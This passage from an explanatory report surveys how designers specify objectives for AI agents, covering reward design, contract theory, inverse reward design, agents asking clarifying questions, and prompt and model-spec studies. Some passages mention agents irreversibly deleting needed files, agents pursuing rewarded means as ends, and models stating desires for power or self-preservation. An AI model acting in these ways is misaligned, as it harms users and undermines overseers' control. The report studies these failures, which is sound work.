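The evidence is limited. Nobody tested the method with real engineers, and the researchers refined it on the same tasks they used to evaluate it. The references are only the best designs found, so the true losses may be higher than the calculated ones. When recalculated against better references, the losses of three accepted designs rose slightly over the limit, to about 5.1 per cent.

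The full method also computes a reference for every reading and tests every design against every reading, so n readings require n² evaluations. No task had more than 18 readings, so none needed more than 324 evaluations. A request with ten missing details, each with three possible values, would have 59,049 readings and need about 3.5 billion evaluations.

A designer who measures regret with an incomplete objective can also get a regret of zero and still miss an important question. For example, reversing a single load doesn't change a structure's compliance, so a check based on compliance would never lead the program to ask which way the load points. Yang and Wang always ask anyway, because the direction matters for other uses of the result.

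### Choosing the terms before the weights

All these methods require someone to have already decided what the objective can contain. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to decide this. The designer lists the task's goals and keeps asking why each one matters until they reach fundamental goals. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time. The designer then picks measurable outcomes, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

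The designer next shortens the list, because every measurement takes resources. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has listed causes and all of them are covered. The designer then looks for the set of measurements that covers everything they care about with the fewest resources.

For example, suppose trip time costs 5 to measure and fuel use costs 4. Both depend only on speed, which costs 1, and route, which costs 2. Measuring speed and route costs 3 and covers all four variables, while measuring trip time and fuel use directly would cost 9.

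A set of measurements is a valid cover if it blocks every path from a starting cause to an outcome the designer cares about. Shi and Knox treat the graph as a network of pipes, with each variable's capacity equal to its cost. The lowest-cost cover is then the lowest-cost set of variables that would cut off the flow, and standard algorithms can find it quickly.

But measuring all the causes isn't enough to express what the designer wants. Shi and Knox's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen terms, but a car may use the least fuel at a moderate speed. If the weight on speed is positive, the agent has a reason to drive as fast as possible, and if it is negative, as slowly as possible. The designer could add a term for speed squared, but they would have to know that the relationship between speed and fuel use is curved. Replacing an outcome with its causes also risks rewarding a means as an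 end, the mistake that trapped the agent in the three-state example.

Once the terms are fixed, a person compares pairs of invented trips, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The algorithm chooses each pair so that the answer cuts through the centre of the region of weights that are still possible. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the required precision. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so their method's advantage over ordinary reward design is still theoretical.

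A rule based on precision can also make the designer ask more questions than necessary. In the disk-space example, narrowing w to a range of less than 0.01 by repeated halving takes seven questions, but a single question at w = 0.1 settles which policy to choose. The extra precision would be useful if the designer wanted to reuse the weights for a different agent or task.

Every question splits the region that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that no contradiction will reveal a mistaken answer. If the person misreads one question, the algorithm may close in on the wrong weights.

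### When the list is wrong

A worst-case rule protects a designer only against the objectives on its list. A designer who assumes that w is below 0.05 will calculate a minimax regret of zero, delete everything, and lose 54 if w is 1. Yang and Wang found the same weakness in their own tests, where a design could pass under every listed reading and fail severely under one just outside the list. Leaving an objective off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so avoiding probabilities doesn't protect the designer from what they haven't thought of. A designer can also exclude the true value of w by treating an unreliable colleague's opinion as a firm limit.

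Making the list longer creates a different problem. Suppose someone suggests that the company relies on every duplicate as a backup, so that deleting them would be worth −30. The worst regret from deleting duplicates then rises from 6 to 30, while the worst regret from doing nothing is 10. Under the rule, the designer should now switch the agent off, even if the chance that anyone relies on the duplicates is one in a million.

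A comparison with expected value shows how much this caution might lower the result. Suppose the old files are either worthless or legally needed, as in the original example, and getting a perfect answer subtracts 1 from the result. The table gives the average result of each plan.

| Probability that the company must keep the files | Delete everything | Delete duplicates | Ask, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
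| 0.01 | 9.40 | 4.00 | 8.94 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.40 |
| 0.2 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 7.80 |

A designer who trusts a probability of 0.01 will delete everything without asking, while one who uses minimax regret with a tolerance of 1 will ask. If 0.01 is right, asking does 0.46 worse on average than deleting everything, but if the probability is really 0.2, asking does 9.8 better. The worst-case rule therefore seems to prevent a large loss in exchange for a small one here, but only because asking lowers the payoff by just 1. If asking lowered it by 8, it would be worse than deleting only duplicates at every probability in the table, yet a designer who followed the tolerance alone would still ask.

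The designer may not need an exact probability to settle the disagreement. If asking carries a penalty of 1, it is better than deleting everything whenever the chance of a legal duty is above 1/54, or about 1.9 per cent. A designer who couldn't defend any particular figure may still be confident that the chance is higher than that.

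## Which gaps can be left for the agent to fill?

A designer can also leave a question open on purpose and rely on the agent to deal with it when it comes up. People who write contracts do this all the time, because describing every circumstance wouldn't be worth the effort.

### Silence and rigid terms

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) explains incomplete contracts by the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. The best contract may leave some behaviour to the agent's discretion by not describing it in enough detail. It may also be rigid, meaning that the agent's obligations don't vary enough with the circumstances.

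*Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000), an earlier working paper on long-term contracts, gives the example of an airport employer who wants a guard to search red bags and no others. Describing one event or one action costs c. A conditional clause about red bags therefore costs 2c, a rigid clause such as "never search bags" costs c, and leaving out any clause about searches costs nothing. The guard's interests are always opposed to the employer's, so without a clause the guard makes the wrong decision every time.

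Suppose one bag in five is red, and the parties have to write the contract before they see the bag. The table gives the expected gain from each contract, minus the cost of writing it.

| Gain from a correct decision | Silence | "Never search bags" | "Search red bags and no others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | −0.2c | −c |
| 3c | 0 | 1.4c | c |
| 10c | 0 | 7c | 8c |

If the rigid clause is right with probability p, which is above one half, silence is best when the gain is below c/p, the conditional clause is best when the gain is above c/(1 − p), and the rigid clause is best in between. Here these limits are 1.25c and 5c. If only one bag in a hundred were red, the conditional clause wouldn't be worth writing unless a correct decision gained more than 100c. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, report the same order for their own models, with discretion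 for tasks with little at stake, rigid terms for those in the middle, and a full solution for those with the most at stake.

Discretion is close to what this report calls omission. Rigidity is only partly like a false statement. The rule "never search bags" misdescribes what the employer wants for one bag in five, but the employer knows that and has decided the exception isn't worth adding a clause. The rule becomes a misspecification if the agent believes it reflects the employer's real view of red bags.

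The harm from a rigid term also depends on whether it makes the agent do too little or too much. If the disk-space agent is told to "delete duplicates only", it can at worst miss a gain of 6. If it is told to "delete everything over a year old", it can do 54 worse than it would under the first instruction.

An AI agent may be more cooperative than the guard. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability g when the designer says nothing, and a wrong guess gains nothing. Saying nothing is then better than either written clause if g is above 0.47 for a decision worth 3c, above 0.8 for one worth 10c, and above 0.98 for one worth 100c. The agent therefore has to guess more reliably when the decision matters more, and more reliably still if a wrong guess does harm.

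All this assumes that the writer already has a complete list of circumstances and that the only effort is in writing clauses for them. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, points out that thinking of the circumstances also takes effort, so people use rules of thumb and leave the contract incomplete. A designer has to think of red bags before deciding that the red-bag clause isn't worth writing.

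### Adding the condition later

A designer who keeps working with the same agent has more options. Battigalli and Maggi (2008) compare three ways for an employer to handle a recurring task. The employer can write a conditional clause at the start, write a plain instruction and change it whenever the situation changes, or start with a plain instruction and replace it with a conditional clause the first time an exception arises. They call the third approach enrichment.

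Suppose each description costs 1, even if the employer has written it before. The normal situation continues into the next period with probability 0.95, an exception continues with probability 0.5, and costs in the next period count for 0.9 as much as costs now. From a normal start, the expected total cost is 2.00 for the conditional clause, 1.76 for changing the instruction each time, and 1.62 for enrichment. Enrichment costs least because it delays writing the conditional clause until the exception arises, which may not happen for a long time. According to Battigalli and Maggi, an earlier study of natural gas contracts in the United States found that many gained conditional clauses over the years.

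But in this model the employer always sees the situation before the guard acts, so the missing clause never causes a mistake. Someone who gives an AI agent a plain instruction and plans to add exceptions later has the same protection only if they see each exception before the agent acts on it. An agent that deletes files overnight could delete a tax record before anyone is awake to add an exception for it.

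### Terms that nobody writes down

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms the parties leave out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither side intends the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, but the agreement states neither condition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use law and culture to fill the gaps in an instruction, as people do.

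To fill a gap, an AI would have to recognise that a case falls outside what the designer wrote, predict which term people would supply, and follow that term even if its written objective gives it no credit for doing so. Language models are probably best at the prediction, since people have written so much about laws, disputes and manners, but it is harder to guarantee that a model will follow the term it predicts.

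People have the same difficulty in a milder form. In Battigalli and Maggi's model of long relationships, the parties leave some tasks to an unwritten understanding, backed by the threat of worse treatment later. In the version with many tasks, they leave unwritten the tasks the agent minds least and write formal terms for those it most wants to avoid, because the temptation to break an unwritten term is strongest there. The disk-space agent's temptation comes from its written goal rather than from dislike of a task, since deleting tax records frees more space than keeping them. Leaving out the colour of the progress bar creates no such temptation.

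How much freedom to give a gap-filler also depends on how much it knows. *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi, 2011) summarises Maggi and Robert Staiger's model of the World Trade Organization's dispute body, which acts as a court for trade agreements. In the model, governments should leave gaps and let the court fill them if its information is accurate enough. If its information is poor, they should write vague or rigid terms and forbid it to complete the agreement. If the quality of its information is between these two levels, they should write vague terms and let it interpret them.

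In this model, it is never best to let the court cancel an obligation that the agreement clearly states. For an AI, the same rule would suit an explicit ban on deleting tax records. But an objective written as reward code gives a clear score to every situation, including those the designer never imagined, so an agent that could never question a clear score would have no gaps to fill.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

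*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to question such a score. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She pictures only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which she never meant to score, and if it takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

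Their method treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she was trying to get good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, and that she mostly succeeded. Each route the robot could take has a list of features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. The true reward for a route is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a true weight. Let w* stand for the true weights, v for the weights Alice writes, and φ(v) for the average features of the robot's routes when it follows v in her training environment. The probability that she writes v is then

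P(v | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ(v))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and w*·φ(v) is the true reward of the behaviour that v produces. The number β measures how good Alice is at choosing weights. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she is more likely to choose weights that work well.

The robot reverses this with Bayes' rule. After seeing v, its probability for any candidate set of true weights w is

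P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ(v′)) over all the weights v′ that Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour any candidate that gave high rewards to everything. Dividing by it makes the robot ask how well v did compared with the alternatives.

Suppose the training map has one dirt route and one grass route. Alice could write weights that lead to either, and she writes the ones that lead to dirt. There are two equally likely candidate objectives, one that makes dirt better by 1 unit and one that makes grass better by 1 unit. With β = 2, Alice would write these weights with probability 0.88 if she preferred dirt and 0.12 if she preferred grass, so the robot's probability that she prefers dirt rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

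The robot's belief about lava doesn't change, because the map has no lava. The number of lava steps is therefore zero whatever Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w).

The robot still has to decide how to act under that uncertainty. If it thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample weights from its beliefs and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

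This kind of caution needs a reference point. If the robot scores staying still as zero under every candidate objective, it moves only when moving is better than staying still under all of them. Of the reference points tested, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best. It makes the robot stick to familiar ground when it is unsure.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, and the experiment measured how often robots touched it. In simple versions, where the robot could recognise each terrain, robots using the method reliably avoided lava. In one of these versions, two sensors agreed about everything in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like a target to one of them. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

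In harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still helped when the reward was calculated directly from the measurements. Both it and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava square as a target. The method did worse because its inference became harder, since it had to find a weighted sum of the measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

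The inference corrects errors that did not affect behaviour in training, whether Alice left something out or gave it an arbitrary false weight. It limits a rigid term to the situations she had in mind.

Later work loosens the method's assumptions and lets the robot ask for help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward needn't come from the same set of functions as the one the designer writes, so a designer could write a simple reward while the agent considers more complicated ones. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system starts from an ordinary written reward, then asks the user about states where it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and such questions would help with that weakness.

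### When the agent is wrong about the designer

With inverse reward design, the agent relies on a model of the person who wrote the reward rather than on the written reward itself. That model can be wrong in several ways, and the disk-space example shows how much damage a simple mistake can do.

Suppose the designer has written a reward that leads the agent to delete all old files, and has tried it on a test folder. The prior probability that the company must keep its old files is 0.2, and β is 0.1. If the test folder contained no files that the law might cover, the test provides no evidence about whether the company must keep them, so the probability stays at 0.2 and a careful agent will delete only duplicates.

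Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the test folder did contain such files. It reasons that a designer who cared about them would probably not have accepted a reward that deleted them. Its estimate of the probability of a legal duty falls to about 0.002, so it deletes everything. The mistake lowers its expected value from 4 to −2.

The same thing happens if the folder did contain legal records but the designer didn't know what they were. In the formula, Alice's mistakes become rarer as they get more serious. With β at 0.1 and two possible behaviours, the designer would choose the worse one 27 per cent of the time if it lost 10 units, but only 0.4 per cent of the time if it lost 54. That is reasonable for slips, since people check important things more carefully. It's a poor model of ignorance, because someone who has never heard of the retention law will overlook it however much is at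 stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their error model simple and leave systematic mistakes by designers to later work.

An agent can also disregard terms the designer chose deliberately. Suppose Alice does think of lava and writes a large penalty for it, but her training map still has none. The formula uses only the behaviour her weights produce on that map, so the penalty doesn't affect what the robot infers. A cautious robot will avoid lava anyway, but if she had written a large reward for treasure and the map had none, it would ignore the reward and avoid treasure too. Maggi's model rules out this cancelling of clear terms. To prevent it, the designer has to tell the agent which situations they had in mind, or include an example of each in training.

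The method also can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of those amounts probably can't express "avoid lava", however carefully the robot reasons about Alice.

### Asking instead of guessing

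Language-model agents can sometimes ask for missing information. *LHAW*, which researchers at Scale AI published in February 2026, measures how much asking helps. The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from fully specified tasks. Each piece concerned the goal (what to produce), a constraint (a limit or method), an input (which file or system to use) or the context (background knowledge, such as who "the team" is).

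The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. The researchers made 285 incomplete versions of the tasks and ran agents on them with and without a way to ask a simulated user questions. They tested five models released between September and December 2025, all of which now have successors.

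The table shows results on 100 incomplete tasks from MCP-Atlas, the only benchmark that pairs each incomplete task with its original. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Solved with full instructions (%) | Solved with information missing (%) | Solved when able to ask (%) | Questions in 300 attempts | Points gained per question |
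|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | about 210 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | about 160 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | about 480 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | about 140 | 0.15 |

The missing information cut success by about half, and asking for it recovered between two fifths and two thirds of the loss. The loss was this large partly because of how the researchers selected tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could all solve, and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had failed every trial without the missing information. Most gaps in everyday instructions are presumably less serious.

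Missing context did the least damage. Without asking questions, Opus 4.5 solved 92 per cent of the tasks that lacked context, 41 per cent of those that lacked an input and 37 per cent of those that lacked a constraint. Asking raised the figures for inputs and constraints to about 84 and 78 per cent. The result for context is tentative because, judging from the percentages, only about a dozen tasks lacked it. It still fits the idea that a capable agent can infer general background but can't guess which of two databases somebody meant.

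GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked over twice as many. Points per question can also mislead, because an agent can score well on that measure by asking very little. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the most points per question in the study, 0.24, yet its success rose by only 4.8 points.

A designer can judge whether an agent should ask more questions partly by how much the extra ones improve its work. In one study, researchers varied how busy the user seemed and measured how much of each task Sonnet 4.5 completed. When its prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The additional 142 questions gained about 0.06 points each, compared with about 0.13 for the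 first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much the interruptions burden the user, which the study didn't measure.

The agents did ask more questions when the answers mattered more. They averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when it was easy to infer and the user was the busy executive.

A model that notices gaps in one kind of work may miss them in another. Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 56 per cent of its 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas but in 11 per cent of its attempts at code repair. Being able to ask didn't raise its success at code repair. Gemini 3 Flash never asked about code. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its code-repair attempts and raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent.

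Some gaps are also easier to spot than others. When models could ask questions on MCP-Atlas, four of the five succeeded more often with two pieces missing than with one. Opus 4.5, for instance, reached 81 per cent with two missing and 74 per cent with one. The tasks weren't the same, so this could be chance, but a larger gap may be more obvious. The researchers also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the phrase could help them detect that something was missing. Vagueness isn't always worse, since *AM-Bench*'s agents did better with ambiguous information than with missing information.

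Agents may notice more gaps if they plan first. When the researchers tried different prompts with GPT-5.2 on the office tasks, the version that wrote a plan before acting asked the most questions. It also had one of the two best results on tasks where the missing information was essential, although elaborate prompting tended to hurt performance on easier tasks.

These results probably overstate how well asking works. The simulated user knew exactly what was missing and never got tired or gave a careless answer. Counting the best of three attempts also hides damage, because an agent that wiped the wrong folder twice and then did the job properly would count as a success. If attempts at a task succeed or fail independently, Opus 4.5's 78 per cent could reflect a single-attempt success rate as low as 40 per cent.

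### What makes a gap safe

A gap is reasonably safe to leave if the agent notices it, can fill it with little effort by asking or looking, and does nothing irreversible before filling it. The disk-space example shows how these conditions trade off against each other.

Suppose the designer writes "Free up some disk space" for an agent that deletes everything old unless it notices the legal question. If it notices, it asks someone who knows the answer, which reduces the expected value by 1 unit, from 8.8 to 7.8. If it doesn't notice, the expected value is −2. The rigid instruction to delete only duplicates has a value of 4, so the designer should leave the gap only if the agent will notice it at least 61 per cent of the time. The agent could also look for the company's retention rules on the disk, which might reduce the value by much less than 1 unit and so make it more attractive to leave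 the gap.

If the agent's mistakes are reversible, it doesn't have to notice the gap. Suppose it moves the old files to a backup drive for a month before deleting them, at no extra cost. If someone notices that the legal records are gone and restores them during that month, the result is worth 2 instead of −50. Leaving the gap is then better than the rigid instruction as long as someone would notice the loss within the month in at least 58 per cent of cases. Tax records might not meet that threshold if nobody opens them until an audit.

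One short rigid term can make many other gaps safer. "Ask before permanently deleting anything that has no other copy" covers the retention law, and also reasons the designer has never thought of for keeping files. The agent would ask more questions, and the term works only if the person answering knows what is at stake. Someone asked "May I delete these 4,000 old files?" may say yes without thinking of the law, but is much less likely to overlook it if asked "Does the company have to keep any of these tax records?" The agent also has to recognise which of its actions are permanent, and some of them, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong address, don't involve deleting anything.

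## Does adding detail help in practice?

An instruction such as "Ask before permanently deleting anything that has no other copy" takes a few seconds to write, so a designer may be tempted to add dozens like it. Turner proved that true information can't lower the expected result if the agent makes the best use of it. In practice, however, details can be false or conflict with one another, or there can be so many that the agent neglects some. Researchers have found each of these problems in hand-written rewards, prompts, and the documents that AI companies use to govern their models.

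### False detail in hand-written rewards

Most people who write reward functions do it by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose researchers described their design process.

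Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards by trial and error. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst task. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise specifies this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97 per cent of participants added other rewards or penalties.

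When the food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, 25 of the 30 final reward functions led a perfect optimiser to do the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had specified the wrong task for at least one layout. (The test also used each participant's own discount factor, so a short-sighted setting may explain some of the failures.)

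The main cause was that 83 per cent of participants scored each state by how good it seemed. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

By a rough calculation, this reward function works only when the food is close enough to the water. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, so a trip to the food allows about ten steps of eating, each worth 0.7 more than drinking. It then has to walk back thirsty, and each of those steps is worth 1.3 less than drinking. If the food is three steps away, the trip gains 7 and loses 3.9. If it is nine steps away, the trip still gains 7 but loses 11.7, so the agent does better by staying at the water. This happens because the participant rewarded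 drinking, which was only a means, as if it were an end.

Only 30 per cent of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time. One of them noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave that state a reward of 0.5.

Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had overfitted their reward functions to one learning algorithm. They took the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward function and whose final choice worked on the easy layouts, and tested each person's final and dropped reward functions with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22, or 68 per cent, had dropped a reward function that did better than their final one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent stayed fed for 138,092 steps of training with the dropped reward function and 1,031 with the final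 one.

The 68 per cent may make overfitting look more serious than it was. The threshold for "better" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 training runs, an advantage of four steps in 200, and each final choice had to hold up against several others under three algorithms. A separate test by Booth and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They ranked 107 of the participants' reward functions under four algorithms and found that the rankings were at most weakly related, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The plain reward came first with two of the algorithms, but a more detailed one came first with each of the other two, so extra detail sometimes helped.

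People chose better rewards when they could check them with Muslimani and colleagues' alignment coefficient. However, the coefficient can mislead a designer if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### How many requirements can a prompt hold?

A prompt can fail even if everything in it is true, because the model may not follow all of it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. A travel adviser, for example, might have to mention visa rules or warn about the weather. They wrote prompts that stated only half of a task's requirements. Automated checks, which agreed with human judgement 95.6 per cent of the time, measured how often the answers met each requirement.

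Stating a requirement usually helped. When a prompt left one out, compliance was 22.6 percentage points lower on average and 93.1 points lower in the worst case. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Models met 70.7 per cent of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that applied under particular conditions, such as weather warnings. A designer with limited space should therefore state conditional requirements before formatting ones.

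Developers seem to write down many requirements that models would guess anyway. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from published prompts, and the models guessed 65.2 per cent of those without being given them.

Developers still have a reason to write down what a model already does, because the next version may not do it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. With the same prompt, one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim, and a developer who wasn't checking for this would have had no warning.

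Stating every requirement in a prompt makes models follow them less reliably. When a prompt contained only one requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. If GPT-4o's failures were independent and equally likely for each requirement, only about one answer in 22 would meet all 19.

We can use these figures to estimate when one more requirement is worth adding. If the decline was steady, each addition reduced GPT-4o's compliance with every other stated requirement by about 0.8 points, or about 14 points in total across 18 others. For Llama 3.3, the total was 19 points. Both totals are below the average gain of 22.6 points from stating a requirement, but far above the gain from stating one that the model would have met anyway. This estimate treats all requirements as equally important, but a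 travel company should accept many answers that are harder to skim to avoid one that recommends a dangerous activity.

Some of the decline came from conflicting requirements, since a product description can't satisfy every layout request at once. But compliance also fell sharply for requirements with no obvious conflict. Llama 3.3 became 63.9 points less likely to mention transport options, and GPT-4o 81.3 points less likely to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions. The drops are the clearest evidence that adding requirements can make a model neglect others.

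They also tested two remedies on Llama 3.3, starting from the prompts with 19 requirements. The first searched for a good subset to state and dropped just over half of the requirements on average. Compliance with the complete list rose from 80 to 84 per cent, although about three quarters of the improvement came from product descriptions. The second kept more of the list but reordered it, merged related items and rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement. This raised compliance to 86 per cent. Much of the crowding may therefore come from how people write long lists, so a designer could try editing a prompt before removing requirements from it.

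These requirements matter less than the information missing in *LHAW*, whose absence roughly halved agents' success. For example, a travel answer without an analogy still answers the question. The study also used prompts that the researchers assembled, and no developers took part.

### Rules that conflict

Documents about model behaviour are much longer than most prompts, so they have more room for contradictions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in it by searching for questions on which models disagree. They had language models write requests that forced a choice between two values from a list of 3,307, such as "diplomatic cooperation". This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios.

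Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement. Three judge models from different companies then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec. In the table, an answer fails if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

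| Scenarios | All five models pass (%) | At least one fails (%) | All five fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3 | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9 | 82.1 | 5.1 |

The last column matters most because if five models answer in very different ways and every answer breaks the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent in those with the least. Zhang and colleagues read examples of these failures and found contradictions in the rules. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving out dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, refusing breaks the first rule and helping may break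 the second.

The document also had gaps. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judges passed all five. Only some of the models suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the document gave the judges no basis for preferring these more helpful answers.

The judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a single judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios rather than 9.7 per cent. One dispute was over a science curriculum for a parent who wanted to leave out evolution and climate change. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving those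 subjects out made it inaccurate. The Model Spec didn't settle when an omission counts as a false statement.

This evidence shows that a detailed document can contain conflicts, but not that its length caused them, because the researchers never compared it with a shorter version. They also wrote the scenarios to force a conflict, so we can't infer much from the percentages about ordinary conversations. Inadequate training may also have caused some failures, since a model could break a consistent rule it had not learned.

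Searching for cases where models disagree also misses conflicts that they all resolve the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as breaking the document's rules about presenting any point of view, but the refusals seem to follow from its rules on factual accuracy.

### General principles or specific rules?

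A designer could try to avoid both conflict and crowding by writing a few broad principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Anthropic's models of the time. One set of 20 principles targeted five kinds of statement, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The other set had nine principles, all versions of "do what's best for humanity". A language model used one of the sets to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers then trained a preference model on those choices to score answers.

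The cleanest comparison kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the principles. The general principles did slightly worse overall than the detailed ones at picking out harmless answers, though the two sets were almost equal for some kinds of statement. The general set did badly on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, scoring nearly 60 per cent when guessing would score 50. Kundu and colleagues suggest that it is harder to see how this trait relates to the good of humanity.

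The general principles seemed to work only in the largest preference model, with 175 billion parameters, and not in one with 52 billion. This fits the idea that a short constitution relies on what the model has already learned from its training text.

The researchers then trained chat models with these scores. Human raters judged one model, which also learned from data about helpfulness, to be nearly as harmless as a model trained with specific principles about harm. It was also less likely to say that it wanted power. Another model learned only from the general principles, which omitted that people want their questions answered, and it became evasive as training continued.

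Kundu and colleagues warn that broad principles leave interpretation to the AI, and that its interpretation will vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of their results, adds that gaining generality may mean losing transparency, because nobody can predict how the model will apply a vague principle. For example, the instruction "free disk space in the company's best interests" covers the retention law in a sense, but the person who writes it can't tell from the text whether the agent will think of that law.

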